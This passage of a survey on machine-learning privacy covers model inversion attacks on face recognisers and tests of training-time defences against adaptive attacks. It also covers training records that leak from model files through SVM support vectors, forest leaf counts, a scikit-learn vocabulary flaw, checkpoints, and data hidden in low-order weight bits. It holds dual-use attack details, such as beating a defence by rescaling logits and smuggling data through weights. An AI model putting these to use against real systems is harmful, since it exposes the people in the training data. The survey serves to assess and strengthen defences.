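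The evidence suggests that model inversion does not reproduce particular training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports an experiment in which the researchers shuffled the names on the FaceScrub photographs before training. The network still learned to give the assigned name for 99.6% of them, which it could do only by memorising individual pictures. The Plug-and-Play Attack failed on this network because photographs with the same assigned name had no common face to recover. Its average FaceNet distance was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a normally trained network.

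In another experiment, the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The attack accuracy was 59%, close to the 63% against a network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The attack can't have copied the deleted pixels, so it must have combined what the network learned from the remaining pixels with what the generator had learned about faces.

These experiments don't rule out recovering individual images by other means. Wen and colleagues include one attack that recovers them from the finished weights, but it relies on a mathematical result for a restricted type of network, trained on two classes under idealised conditions.

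### Comparing with people outside the training set

None of the usual measures shows how much a reconstruction depends on the target being in the training data. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on data protection law, describes inversion as recovering data about people in the training set more accurately than anyone could infer it for people outside the set. In the warfarin and survey studies, researchers could run the same attack on both groups, but a face classifier has no class for someone outside the training set, so the comparison needs a different design.

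An evaluator can compare each reconstruction with photographs of outsiders who look like the target. Suppose a judge accepts 28% of reconstructions as the target but also accepts 20% as the lookalike. Most of the apparent success would then come from general resemblance, and only the eight-point difference would be evidence that the attack had singled out the target.

Another option is to keep some photographs of each person out of training. If the reconstruction of Anna is as close to her unused photographs as to those in the training set, the attack has revealed what she looks like without reproducing any particular picture. If it is consistently closer to the training photographs, the attack has also revealed details specific to them, such as a hairstyle she wore only when they were taken.

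## Training methods meant to resist inversion, and whether they hold

Limiting queries and hiding scores no longer protect a model once someone copies its file. A defence applied during training changes the weights, so every copy of the file includes it. Researchers have proposed many such defences, and most sharply lower attack accuracy in the standard tests. In 2026 researchers looked more closely at why these defences work and whether they withstand adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence.

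### What the methods change

Two of the older methods, MID and BiDO, penalise a network for keeping information about its input. As a picture passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much of the picture these representations preserve. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the picture and a late representation. BiDO penalises another measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), between the picture and the representations at several depths. It also rewards dependence between the representations and the correct labels, to keep the network accurate. Both methods rely on the assumption that an attacker can't recover what the network has discarded.

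TL-DMI takes a network already trained on public pictures, freezes its early layers, usually the first six, and trains only the later layers on the private pictures. Developers usually start with a similar network but adjust all its weights using the private pictures.

Negative label smoothing changes the answers that the network learns to give. The usual target for a photograph of Anna is 1 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. With C people and a smoothing strength α, the targets become

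Anna: 1 − α + α/C  everyone else: α/C

Ordinary label smoothing uses a positive α, which makes the network less confident. If α is instead −0.05 and there are 530 people, the training target is 1.0499 for the correct person and slightly below zero for everyone else. No probability can exceed 1, so training keeps pushing the network towards extreme confidence. This overconfidence disrupts the attacker's search, which relies on gradual changes in the score.

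MIDRE erases a random part of each training photograph, so the network often trains on incomplete faces. With Trap-MID, the developer trains the network to label any picture containing a particular pattern "Anna". An attacker's search can then reach a high score by reproducing the pattern instead of Anna's face.

Mixup is a standard training technique that developers use to make networks work better on new data. It blends pairs of training pictures, and blends their targets in the same proportions:

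x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

A picture that is 70% Anna and 30% Ben has a target of 0.7 for Anna and 0.3 for Ben. The developer draws the blend proportion, λ, at random for each pair, and a setting called α (unrelated to the smoothing strength) controls how even the blends tend to be.

### Do the defences remove information?

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) tests the assumption behind MID and BiDO. The researchers trained ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub with each defence and measured HSIC between the photographs and the networks' representations at four depths. They then ran the Plug-and-Play Attack, which searches a ready-made face generator.

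| Training | Attack accuracy | HSIC, from earliest to latest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| MID | 39.1% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.0% | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 |
| BiDO, retuned to lower HSIC | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

The two most effective defences barely changed HSIC, and BiDO, which is supposed to lower it, raised it slightly. When the researchers retuned BiDO so that it did lower HSIC, the attack became slightly more successful.

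The last row also casts doubt on HSIC as a measure of information. Each representation is computed from the one before, so information lost early can't reappear later. HSIC rises from 1.3 to 71.8 in that row, so it can't be measuring the total amount of information about the picture. The experiment is good evidence that lowering HSIC does not protect the data, but a network that retained less information might still leak less. In the same paper's other experiments, which address that possibility more directly, the attack failed on a network that had memorised photographs with shuffled names, and largely succeeded on one that had never seen 97.8% of the pixels.

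Less accurate networks tend to leak less even without a defence, so for comparison the researchers stopped training one undefended network early. It named 91.7% of new photographs correctly, and attack accuracy against it was 63.4%. BiDO was about one point more accurate but leaked considerably more, so early stopping was a better defence for nearly the same loss of accuracy. TL-DMI, at 91.1% accuracy, clearly did better than early stopping under the standard attack.

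### Features that people cannot see

The researchers' own explanation involves adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Such changes work because networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer, even on new pictures, but that people can't see and a slight disturbance can destroy. A network that recognises Anna mainly by these patterns can be accurate without giving an attacker much help in reconstructing her face.

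To test this, the researchers measured how often each network still named people correctly after the most damaging small change they could find. When no pixel could change by more than 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the undefended FaceScrub network was still right 89.9% of the time, while the TL-DMI network was never right. Across 18 networks, either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, a formula based on accuracy with and without such changes closely predicted inversion attack accuracy, with an R² of 0.95. Eighteen networks are few for a formula with four predictors, and the correlation alone can't establish the cause.

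The researchers therefore designed a training method, anti-adversarial training or AT-AT, that makes a network rely more on non-robust features:

1. Take a photograph of Anna and pick another person at random, say Ben.
2. Find a tiny change to the photograph that makes the current network answer "Ben".
3. Adjust the weights so that the network answers "Anna" for the original photograph and "Ben" for the altered one.

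Training minimises L(x, Anna) + λ · L(x + δ, Ben), where x is the photograph of Anna, δ is the tiny change to it, L is the training error and λ sets the weight of the second term. The altered photograph still looks like Anna, so the network can learn to answer "Ben" only from the invisible pattern. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the network to answer "Anna" for the altered photograph, so that it learns to ignore such patterns.

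The researchers trained ten networks, using AT-AT on five chosen at random. Attack accuracy averaged 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for those trained with AT-AT. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, although AT-AT may also change the network in other ways that hinder the attack.

AT-AT makes a recogniser extremely sensitive to small changes in the image. In later measurements by Smith and colleagues, a ResNet-152 trained this way correctly identified the person in 94.1% of FaceScrub test photographs, but in only 11.9% after changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel. The same changes barely affected an undefended network. AT-AT would therefore be a poor choice for a recogniser that controls access to something valuable if an intruder could tamper with the image.

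### False confidence about strangers

*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) offers a different explanation for three of the defences. The researchers showed networks faces of people not in the training data and recorded the highest confidence score for each face. The average was 0.42 for an undefended FaceScrub network, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for negative label smoothing. They also trained eight versions of each defence at different settings but with similar test accuracy. Within each defence, versions that gave strangers higher scores resisted the attack better, with correlations between confidence and attack success of −0.91 to −0.96.

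A generative attack starts from random faces that effectively belong to no one in the target classifier's training data. The undefended network's confidence that the generated face was Anna's rose gradually as the face became more like hers. In the defended networks, confidence reached its maximum while the face was still far from Anna's. The gradient then shrank, and the search stopped at the wrong face.

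The same overconfidence makes a recogniser worse at rejecting strangers. A system that has to reject them usually accepts only faces that score above a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known people, the undefended network wrongly accepted 19% of strangers, and the one trained with negative label smoothing accepted 98%, which on a watchlist would match almost every passer-by to somebody.

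In another experiment, the researchers divided all the defended model's logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by a number T. This lowers confidence without changing which name comes first, so test accuracy stays the same. As T rose from 4 to 35, average confidence about strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. The researchers present this as a test of their explanation, but anyone who has the model file can also use it to get round the defence by dividing the logits by 35.

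The experiment supports the explanation less clearly than it seems to. The Plug-and-Play Attack's default loss first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, so scaling them all by the same factor leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged. If the researchers used that loss here, as they say they did in their main tests, softening could not have restored a shrinking gradient and must have helped the attacker choose better starting and final faces instead.

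False confidence about strangers' faces doesn't explain every defence's results. On FaceScrub, the TL-DMI and Trap-MID networks' confidence about strangers was not unusually high, at 0.48 and 0.35. BiDO+, which adds training on strangers' faces to BiDO, lowered confidence about strangers to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

### A different loss and a larger step

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested these defences against the Plug-and-Play Attack with two ordinary settings changed. They kept the target classifiers and the face generator the same, but increased the attack's initial step size tenfold and replaced its loss. One version used plain cross-entropy, and the other used cross-entropy with negatively smoothed targets, which applies the idea behind the negative label smoothing defence to the attack.

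Negative smoothing helps the attacker because it keeps the gradient from fading. When the classifier's confidence is 0.999, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to Anna's logit is only 0.001, but with a target of 1.0499 instead of 1 it is about 0.051. The search therefore keeps moving after the classifier is nearly certain, and the larger steps can carry it past places where smaller ones would get stuck.

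The table shows attack accuracy against ResNet-152 networks under the standard attack and under the strongest of the three versions, the standard one included.

| Training | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
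| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, the Trap-MID network leaked more under the strongest attack than an undefended network did under the standard attack. On CelebA, MID raised attack accuracy by nearly nine points over the undefended network. A real attacker couldn't check results against the private photographs to pick the best version of the attack, but could use the one with negative smoothing, which came within four points of the best result in every row.

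These defences still reduce attack accuracy. The strongest attack also did better against the undefended networks, and compared with those, TL-DMI roughly halved attack accuracy on FaceScrub, while MIDRE and Trap-MID lowered it by about 40 points on CelebA. However, the attacks used the same settings for every defence, so an attacker who knew which defence the developer had used might do better.

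The best settings also depend on the attack. With IF-GMI, which searches deeper inside the generator, the same changes raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2% but made the attack less successful against most of the other networks. Without these changes, IF-GMI already reached 77.4% against MIDRE and 76.1% against Mixup on FaceScrub.

Papers on earlier defences tried some adaptive attacks. Trap-MID considered attackers who knew about the decoy patterns, and MIDRE tested one who knew which parts of the images were erased during training. The negative label smoothing paper tried a different loss and a larger step size, but Smith and colleagues point out that it never combined the two.

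### Scoring the same faces twice

Smith and colleagues also scored these reconstructions with their second evaluation classifier, whose adversarial training makes it rely more on visible facial features. For a FaceScrub recogniser that had also undergone strong adversarial training, attack accuracy was 43.0% under the usual evaluation classifier and 90.1% under the second, on the same images. The usual classifier had probably missed facial structure that the attack had recovered.

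For the other defences, the second classifier often gave attacks lower scores than the usual one did. It scored the strongest attack at 47.6% against negative label smoothing and 65.5% against Trap-MID, while the usual classifier scored it at 69.2% and 87.3%. The second classifier scored the standard attack at only 6.9% and 23.2%. Both classifiers gave the strongest attack much higher scores than the standard one.

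The second classifier also strengthens the link between inversion and adversarial robustness. The July paper's formula predicted leakage poorly when Smith and colleagues applied it to 32 networks it had not been fitted to, with a pseudo-R² (a similar measure of fit) of 0.32. They then fitted a new formula to 16 networks, using the strongest attacks and the second evaluation classifier, which raised the pseudo-R² on the same 32 networks to 0.74. The July paper predicted that defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients, such as Trap-MID, would be exceptions, but much of the apparent exception came from weak attacks.

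Training a recogniser to resist adversarial examples may make it easier to invert. Under the standard attack on FaceScrub, the second evaluation classifier recognised 93% of reconstructions from a network with mild adversarial training, compared with 46% from an undefended one. That classifier may recognise more reconstructions from networks trained the way it was, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

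### The disagreement over Mixup

*Confidently Wrong* recommends Mixup, which lowered attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.93% to 10.93% and test accuracy by less than two points. In the paper's main comparison, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy of any defence in seven of eight settings, and it did not make the network more confident about people outside the training data. Mixing the pictures appears to be essential, since label smoothing, which softens the targets but leaves the pictures unchanged, resulted in an attack accuracy of 86.27%. However, Smith and colleagues found that Mixup protected much less well against the strongest attack, with attack accuracy rising from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA and from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub.

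Adaptive attacks explain only part of the difference. Even with the standard attack, the same type of network and the same collection of faces, the figures were 10.93% and 48.8%. Smith and colleagues mixed pictures with α set to 0.4, at which the fainter picture makes up about 16% of the blend on average. *Confidently Wrong* used 2.5, which raises that share to about 33%. Stronger mixing probably accounts for much of the gap, although the two groups also trained their networks separately.

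*Confidently Wrong* tested both attacks "under their original protocols", so its results don't show whether strong mixing resists an adaptive attack. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the paper found that Mixup left the attacker with weaker gradients, which a larger step size or a different loss can sometimes overcome. Until someone runs the October attack on a network trained with α at 2.5, the 10.93% figure describes resistance to only one attack.

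AT-AT is the only method in the table that the new settings hardly affected, and it also held up against IF-GMI, with an attack accuracy of 7.1%. But the evidence for it comes mainly from the laboratory that invented it, which also carried out the October study. *Confidently Wrong* reports tests on separately trained AT-AT networks, where attack accuracy was 20.7% on FaceScrub and, for one network design on CelebA, 56.4%, compared with 65.1% without any defence.

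Smith and colleagues also did not design an attack specifically for AT-AT. Someone with the file could, for example, use the protected network to label public faces, train an ordinary surrogate on those labels and invert the surrogate. Smith and colleagues did not test this attack, and they describe AT-AT as an experimental tool rather than a practical defence.

### Differential privacy

All these defences could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in exactly one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

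Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Differentially private training limits how much changing one training record can affect the probability of producing any particular trained network. If ε is 1, the change can make any network at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit also covers anything someone later computes from the network, including a reconstruction, so it still holds after the file has leaked.

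The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, which changes each training step:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record.
3. Clip any gradient that is longer than a limit C, replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and adjust the weights.

With C set to 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. No single record can then shift the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Every step adds to the privacy loss, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total, ε.

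### What the noise costs

Mokhtari and colleagues measured how much differential privacy lowered a network's performance at grading 35,126 eye scans for diabetic eye disease. Their measure, AUC, is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. A network first trained on public pictures scored 83.6 without privacy, 80.8 at ε = 8 and 69.3 at ε = 1. The same design trained only on the scans scored 62.0 without privacy and 55.5 at ε = 1.

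How much accuracy a classifier loses when trained with differential privacy depends heavily on whether suitable public data exist. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD at ε = 1, while the same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% at the same ε for a similar network first trained on public pictures resembling CIFAR-10's. They warn that progress on such pictures doesn't carry over to medical images.

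*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* introduces a method that reaches 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The method protects only the images, whereas DP-SGD also protects the labels, which in a face recogniser are people's names.

Jin and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a face recogniser for 1,000 people, then ran the label-only attack BREP-MI on it. A little noise lowered attack accuracy from 73% to 44% and the recogniser's own accuracy from 100% to 97.3%. More noise lowered attack accuracy to 17%, but also lowered the recogniser's accuracy to 61.7%. Even with this noise, ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million. A limit of e raised to the power of 3 million is too large to guarantee any privacy, so these networks had only the practical protection that the noise provided. Like the other defences, this one might do worse against an attack adapted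 to it.

### Thirty photographs of one person

The definition protects a single record, and in most work on images a record is one picture. That makes the guarantee weak for a person who appears in many of them. The CelebA selection in these studies has 30,038 photographs of 1,000 people, or about 30 each. The researchers held some of them back for validation and testing, but suppose a developer trains on all 30 photographs of Anna. To compare training with and without her, replace her photographs one at a time. Each replacement can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε, so, leaving δ aside,

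Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^(30ε) · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

where X′ now differs in all 30 photographs. If ε is 1 for each photograph, the bound for Anna is 30, and e³⁰ is about 10 trillion. The allowance δ grows as well. With δ at 0.00001, its total passes 1 after 13 photographs, and the inequality then holds for any training method at all. This is only an upper limit, and the network may leak far less, but the guarantee no longer gives Anna any meaningful assurance.

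The problem is milder when a class is a disease. One collection of chest X-rays that Mokhtari and colleagues used has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 images per patient. An ε of 1 per image therefore gives an average patient a bound of about 3.5.

A developer can instead treat everything that comes from one person as a single record, an approach that *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) calls user-level privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends this when people contribute several pictures, but notes that the developer must decide whether the "user" is the person who took a picture or anyone who appears in it. Finding everyone who appears may require face recognition. The developer also has to limit how many examples each person contributes. *DPolicy* (2025) explains that without a limit, one person could have unlimited influence,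 and hiding that influence would take infinite noise.

A strong guarantee of this kind conflicts with the purpose of a face recogniser. Suppose the list of 1,000 names is fixed, and a network trained without Anna's photographs would name a new picture of her correctly one time in 1,000, by luck. With ε at 1 for the whole person, training on her photographs can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. For the network to recognise her 90% of the time, ε would have to be at least ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8, ignoring δ. Keeping just one photograph of each person doesn't avoid this limit, because the network still has to learn something specific about Anna to recognise her.

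## Training data stored or hidden in the model file

Training a classifier to resist inversion doesn't protect training records stored in its file. Some methods need stored records to make predictions. Software can also save data that nobody meant to keep, and compromised training code can hide records in the weights. In many of these cases, anyone who has the file and knows where to look can read the data directly instead of approximating it through inversion.

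### Methods that need their training records

A k-nearest-neighbours model has to keep every training record, because it predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the most common outcome among the k most similar patients in those records.

A support vector machine (SVM) keeps only some of them. It separates two classes with a boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest records on each side. Records well clear of the gap have no effect on the boundary, so the SVM can discard them. It keeps the rest, the support vectors, and classifies a new record x by the sign of

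f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its class (1 or −1), and αᵢ is its positive weight, learned in training. The kernel K measures how similar two records are, and b is a constant. Every prediction compares x with the support vectors, so the file has to include them.

*Instance based attacks* is a demonstration from SACRO-ML, a set of tools for checking models before they leave a trusted research environment. It trains an SVM on public hospital data to predict whether a patient died. The training data have one row for each of 798 patients, with six facts in each row: age, sex, body mass index, the day of the week they entered intensive care, whether they had liver disease, and whether they had chronic lung disease. The saved model contains exact copies of 441 of these rows, including one for an 87-year-old with a body mass index of 24 who had neither disease. For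 each copied row, the model also stores its position in the training table and its αᵢyᵢ, whose sign shows whether the patient died.

The share is probably so high because six facts don't predict death very well. When the two classes overlap, many records fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the SVM has to keep them all.

Saving the model in a safer file format such as safetensors, which can't run code when loaded, would not remove the 441 rows, because they are an ordinary array of numbers. Keeping the model behind a prediction service helps because users see only its predictions. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, knew of no way to extract the rows stored in SVMs or nearest-neighbour models through queries alone.

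### When the stored rows can go

A linear SVM is an exception. Its kernel is the plain product xᵢ · x, so the sum in the formula simplifies:

f(x) = w · x + b, where w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

The developer can calculate w once, save it with b and delete the rows. The predictions stay exactly the same.

The two-feature example, with targets at (1, 1) and (2, 2) and other records at (0, 1) and (1, 3), shows what this removes. An SVM trained on those four records keeps (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 3), with α values of 2.5, 2 and 0.5. This gives

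w = 2.5 · (1, 1) − 2 · (0, 1) − 0.5 · (1, 3) = (2, −1)

and b is 0. The reduced file needs only the numbers 2, −1 and 0. A training set with just two records, a target at (1, 1) and another at (0.2, 1.4), would produce the same three numbers, so nobody could work out the original records from them alone.

Developers have to check that their software makes this reduction. In scikit-learn, the general SVC class saves the rows even when its kernel is linear, while LinearSVC saves only w and b. For most curved boundaries the reduction is impossible because the equivalent of w would have infinitely many entries, or far too many to store. The owner then has to choose another method, provide access to the model only through a service, or treat the file as a copy of the records.

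Deleting the rows doesn't always remove every trace of them. For some neural networks trained for long enough, a similar formula describes the weights θ:

θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(xᵢ; θ)

where Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ(xᵢ; θ) is its gradient with respect to the weights for training record xᵢ, and λᵢ plays the part of αᵢ. An attacker who has θ can search for records that satisfy the equation. A linear SVM gives the attacker only one equation per feature, but a network gives one per weight, which can be enough to determine many records.

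Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tested this on networks that each learned to separate two classes from 500 pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects. They compared three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The attack recovered pictures close to individual training images from networks trained with Muon, without using an image generator. It recovered coarser versions from networks trained with plain gradient descent, and mostly unrecognisable ones from those trained with Adam, a very common optimiser. This is direct evidence that finished weights can reveal particular training images, although only for small training sets and a restricted type of network. Habani and colleagues don't claim that Adam guarantees privacy.

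### Rebuilding a table from a forest

Decision tree files often include counts of training records, as the downloadable BigML trees did, though they don't contain the records themselves. Common software saves one count per class at each leaf, where a path through the tree ends, so a leaf with a count of one describes a single person.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built differently from the same data. Combining their counts reveals more than any one tree does. Suppose a hospital trains two small trees on three patients:

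| Tree | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on smoking | Smokers | 1 | 0 |
| Splits on smoking | Non-smokers | 0 | 2 |
| Splits on age | Over 65 | 1 | 1 |
| Splits on age | 65 or under | 0 | 1 |

Only one patient died, so that patient was a smoker over 65. The two survivors were both non-smokers, one over 65 and one not. The reader can therefore reconstruct the whole table from the counts. If a third tree split only on sex and showed one man and one woman among the survivors, the reader could not tell which of them was over 65. A deeper tree that split on both age and sex would show this.

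In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) reconstructed training data from whole random forests using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. They trained each forest on 100 people from Florida criminal records, the US census or a Taiwanese credit card dataset, with 15 to 22 yes-or-no facts about each person. When every tree used all 100 people and could grow without limit, the solver recovered the entire training table without error from the largest forests. For forests of 100 trees, it took between about 2 and 3.5 minutes on average.

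By default, scikit-learn trains each tree on a random sample in which some people appear several times and others not at all. The solver must then guess how often each person appeared in each tree. It still recovered most of the data, but never all of it. Ferry and colleagues compared this result with random guessing that ignored how common each attribute was, so general patterns in the population could explain part of the success, though not the errorless reconstructions. The attacker needed to know the number of records and the possible values of each attribute, and could recover numerical attributes only as ranges, such as an age between two of the forest's splits.

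A model file can reveal how many training records are in each leaf of a tree even if the software doesn't save those counts. For each leaf, XGBoost, a popular program that builds trees one after another, saves a sum that measures how strongly the leaf's records influenced training. With two classes and a starting prediction of 0.5, each record adds exactly 0.25 to that sum in the first tree, so a leaf with a sum of 0.25 contains one person's record. *TimberStrike* (2025) uses these sums to reconstruct training data when several organisations train such trees together.

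### Larger leaves and noisy counts

A tree needs the class proportions in its leaves to make a prediction, but not the number of people who reached each node. Removing those counts and rounding the proportions takes away much of the information the solver uses. Ferry and colleagues left attacks on trees without these counts to later work.

A developer can also set a minimum leaf size before training. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, compare a leaf to a cell in a published table; statistical offices withhold cells that cover too few people. They trained trees, forests and XGBoost models on six datasets with thousands of combinations of settings, then ran a strong membership inference attack on each. Deep trees with small leaves were among the riskiest, and the ranking of settings by risk was similar across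 the datasets.

Avoiding the risky settings reduced accuracy only slightly. On one medical dataset, it lowered the best forest's AUC by 0.005 (out of 1, not 100) and the attack's AUC by 0.13. But some models that passed all of Preen and Smith's checks on tree structure still leaked who was in the training data. A minimum leaf size also applies to each tree separately, so an attacker who compares many trees may isolate someone who shares a leaf with nine other people in every tree.

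Adding noise to the counts can give a formal guarantee of differential privacy. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) tested forests that divide their privacy budget ε equally among the trees. With 20 trees and ε = 10, each tree gets a budget of 0.5, and the noise typically shifts each count by about two people. Their solver searched for the training table most likely to have produced the noisy counts. The noise made reconstruction less successful, but the only forests that fully resisted reconstruction predicted no better than a program that gives everyone the same answer.

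These forests were also trained on only 100 people, so the trade-off between privacy and accuracy probably looks starker than it would for a large hospital. The noise needed for a given ε doesn't grow with the number of patients, so it distorts a count of 500 much less than a count of 5.

### Words that the software threw away

Before a classifier can sort emails, a program called a vectoriser must turn each one into numbers, usually one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Developers often set the vectoriser to ignore words that appear in very few emails. Until version 1.5.0, released in May 2024, scikit-learn's vectorisers removed those words from the vocabulary but kept them in a separate list, `stop_words_`, which went into the saved file.

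A minimum frequency setting would typically exclude a password that someone typed in a single email from the vocabulary and add it to the list of discarded words, which was saved in the model file. NVD's *CVE-2024-5206 Detail* (2024), the US government's entry for the flaw, says the list could contain passwords or keys, but doesn't report that any were found.

OSV, another public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 4.7 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2024-5206* (2024), partly because the attacker needs local access. That requirement offers little protection if the owner has published the file, because everyone who downloads it has the list on their own machine.

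Updating the software doesn't clean files that already exist. scikit-learn's *Version 1.5* (2024) tells developers to retrain their old vectorisers or clear the list of discarded words by hand, which doesn't affect predictions. The vocabulary has to stay in the file, and it can also be sensitive. A patient's surname that appears in enough hospital letters will pass the minimum frequency and remain in every version of the file. Before releasing a text classifier, a developer should read the vocabulary as well as the discarded words.

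### Layer averages

The DeepInversion attack uses the running averages from batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. It searches for a picture that produces similar values inside the network. However, the averages summarise the whole training set, and *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* notes that searches of this kind often miss fine detail.

The model can make predictions without storing the averages separately. For each value z, the layer calculates γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ is the stored average, σ is the stored spread, and γ and β are weights. All four are fixed after training, so the developer can store just two numbers instead, γ/σ to multiply z by and β − γμ/σ to add. The output is the same, but an attacker can no longer read μ and σ from the file. This removes a convenient clue, but inversion is still possible because the two new numbers depend on the training data.

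### Training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a file that lets a developer resume interrupted training. Besides the weights, it usually contains the optimiser's state. Adam, for example, keeps two more numbers for each weight, one of them a running average of recent gradients:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

where g is the gradient from the latest batch of records. Gradients can reveal a great deal. In federated learning, attackers have reconstructed individual pictures by searching for inputs that would produce the gradients that the participants shared.

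A checkpoint could plausibly leak records in a similar way, but those experiments don't show it. The attackers had the gradient from a known training step, while m averages gradients from many steps. The latest batch contributes 10% of the average, the one before it 9%, and the last ten together about 65%. An attacker would have to separate these contributions. A series of checkpoints saved close together might make this easier, because the differences between them show how the weights moved.

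Once training has finished, the developer can export the weights alone and delete the checkpoints, because prediction doesn't use the optimiser's state. File size is a quick way to check whether a file still contains that state. A network with 11.7 million weights takes about 47 MB at four bytes per weight, or about 140 MB if the file also includes the two extra numbers Adam stores for each weight.

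### Names, categories and file paths

A face recogniser that outputs names needs a list of those names, and developers often keep it in the model file. Anyone who opens the file can then see who was in the training data, without needing a membership inference attack. The owner can use numbers for the classes in the file and keep the list of names elsewhere.

Programs that prepare tables for training can also leave lists of the original values in the model file. For instance, a program that turns postcodes into numbers typically stores every postcode in the training data, including one that belonged to a single patient. Grouping rare values before training keeps them out of the file.

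Some training scripts also save their own settings, which may include a file path with an employee's username or the name of a hospital ward. Whether a file leaks anything this way depends on the script, so for model files in general the risk is only plausible. The owner can easily check for such details, because the text is readable, and can delete whatever isn't needed for prediction. A file converted to safetensors still needs checking, since that format can also store descriptive text.

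### Data hidden in the low-order bits

A person can smuggle data out of a secure facility by hiding it in a model's weights. Song and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer trains a classifier on private data using someone else's code. The code can't connect to the internet, and its author never sees the training but later obtains the finished model, perhaps because the developer publishes it.

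Computers commonly store each weight in 32 bits, and changing the lowest 8 alters its value by at most about 0.003%. Malicious code can train a normal classifier and then replace those low bits with bits from the training records. The code's author recovers the records by reading the same bits in order.

Song and colleagues increased the number of replaced bits until accuracy began to suffer. The classifiers tolerated far more than eight:

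| Classifier's task | Bits replaced in each weight | Data hidden | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 18 | 1.0 MB | −0.14 points |
| Sex, from a face | 22 | 2.2 MB | −0.14 points |
| Name, from a face | 18 | 1.0 MB | −0.13 points |
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 22 | 7.2 MB | +0.02 points |

Song and colleagues hid 70% of a newsgroup classifier's training texts in the model, compressed to 7.2 MB. The classifier was a linear SVM, so a check for stored rows would have found nothing. They also encrypted the data before hiding it, which makes the replaced bits look random.

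Larger networks can hold more hidden data. A network with 11.7 million weights and 8 spare bits in each can hold 11.7 MB. An uncompressed colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 bytes, so about 950 would fit without making the file larger.

The owner can destroy data hidden this way by overwriting the low-order bits with random ones, which barely affects the classifier. Rounding the weights to 8-bit numbers, as developers often do to make models smaller and faster, also destroys it.

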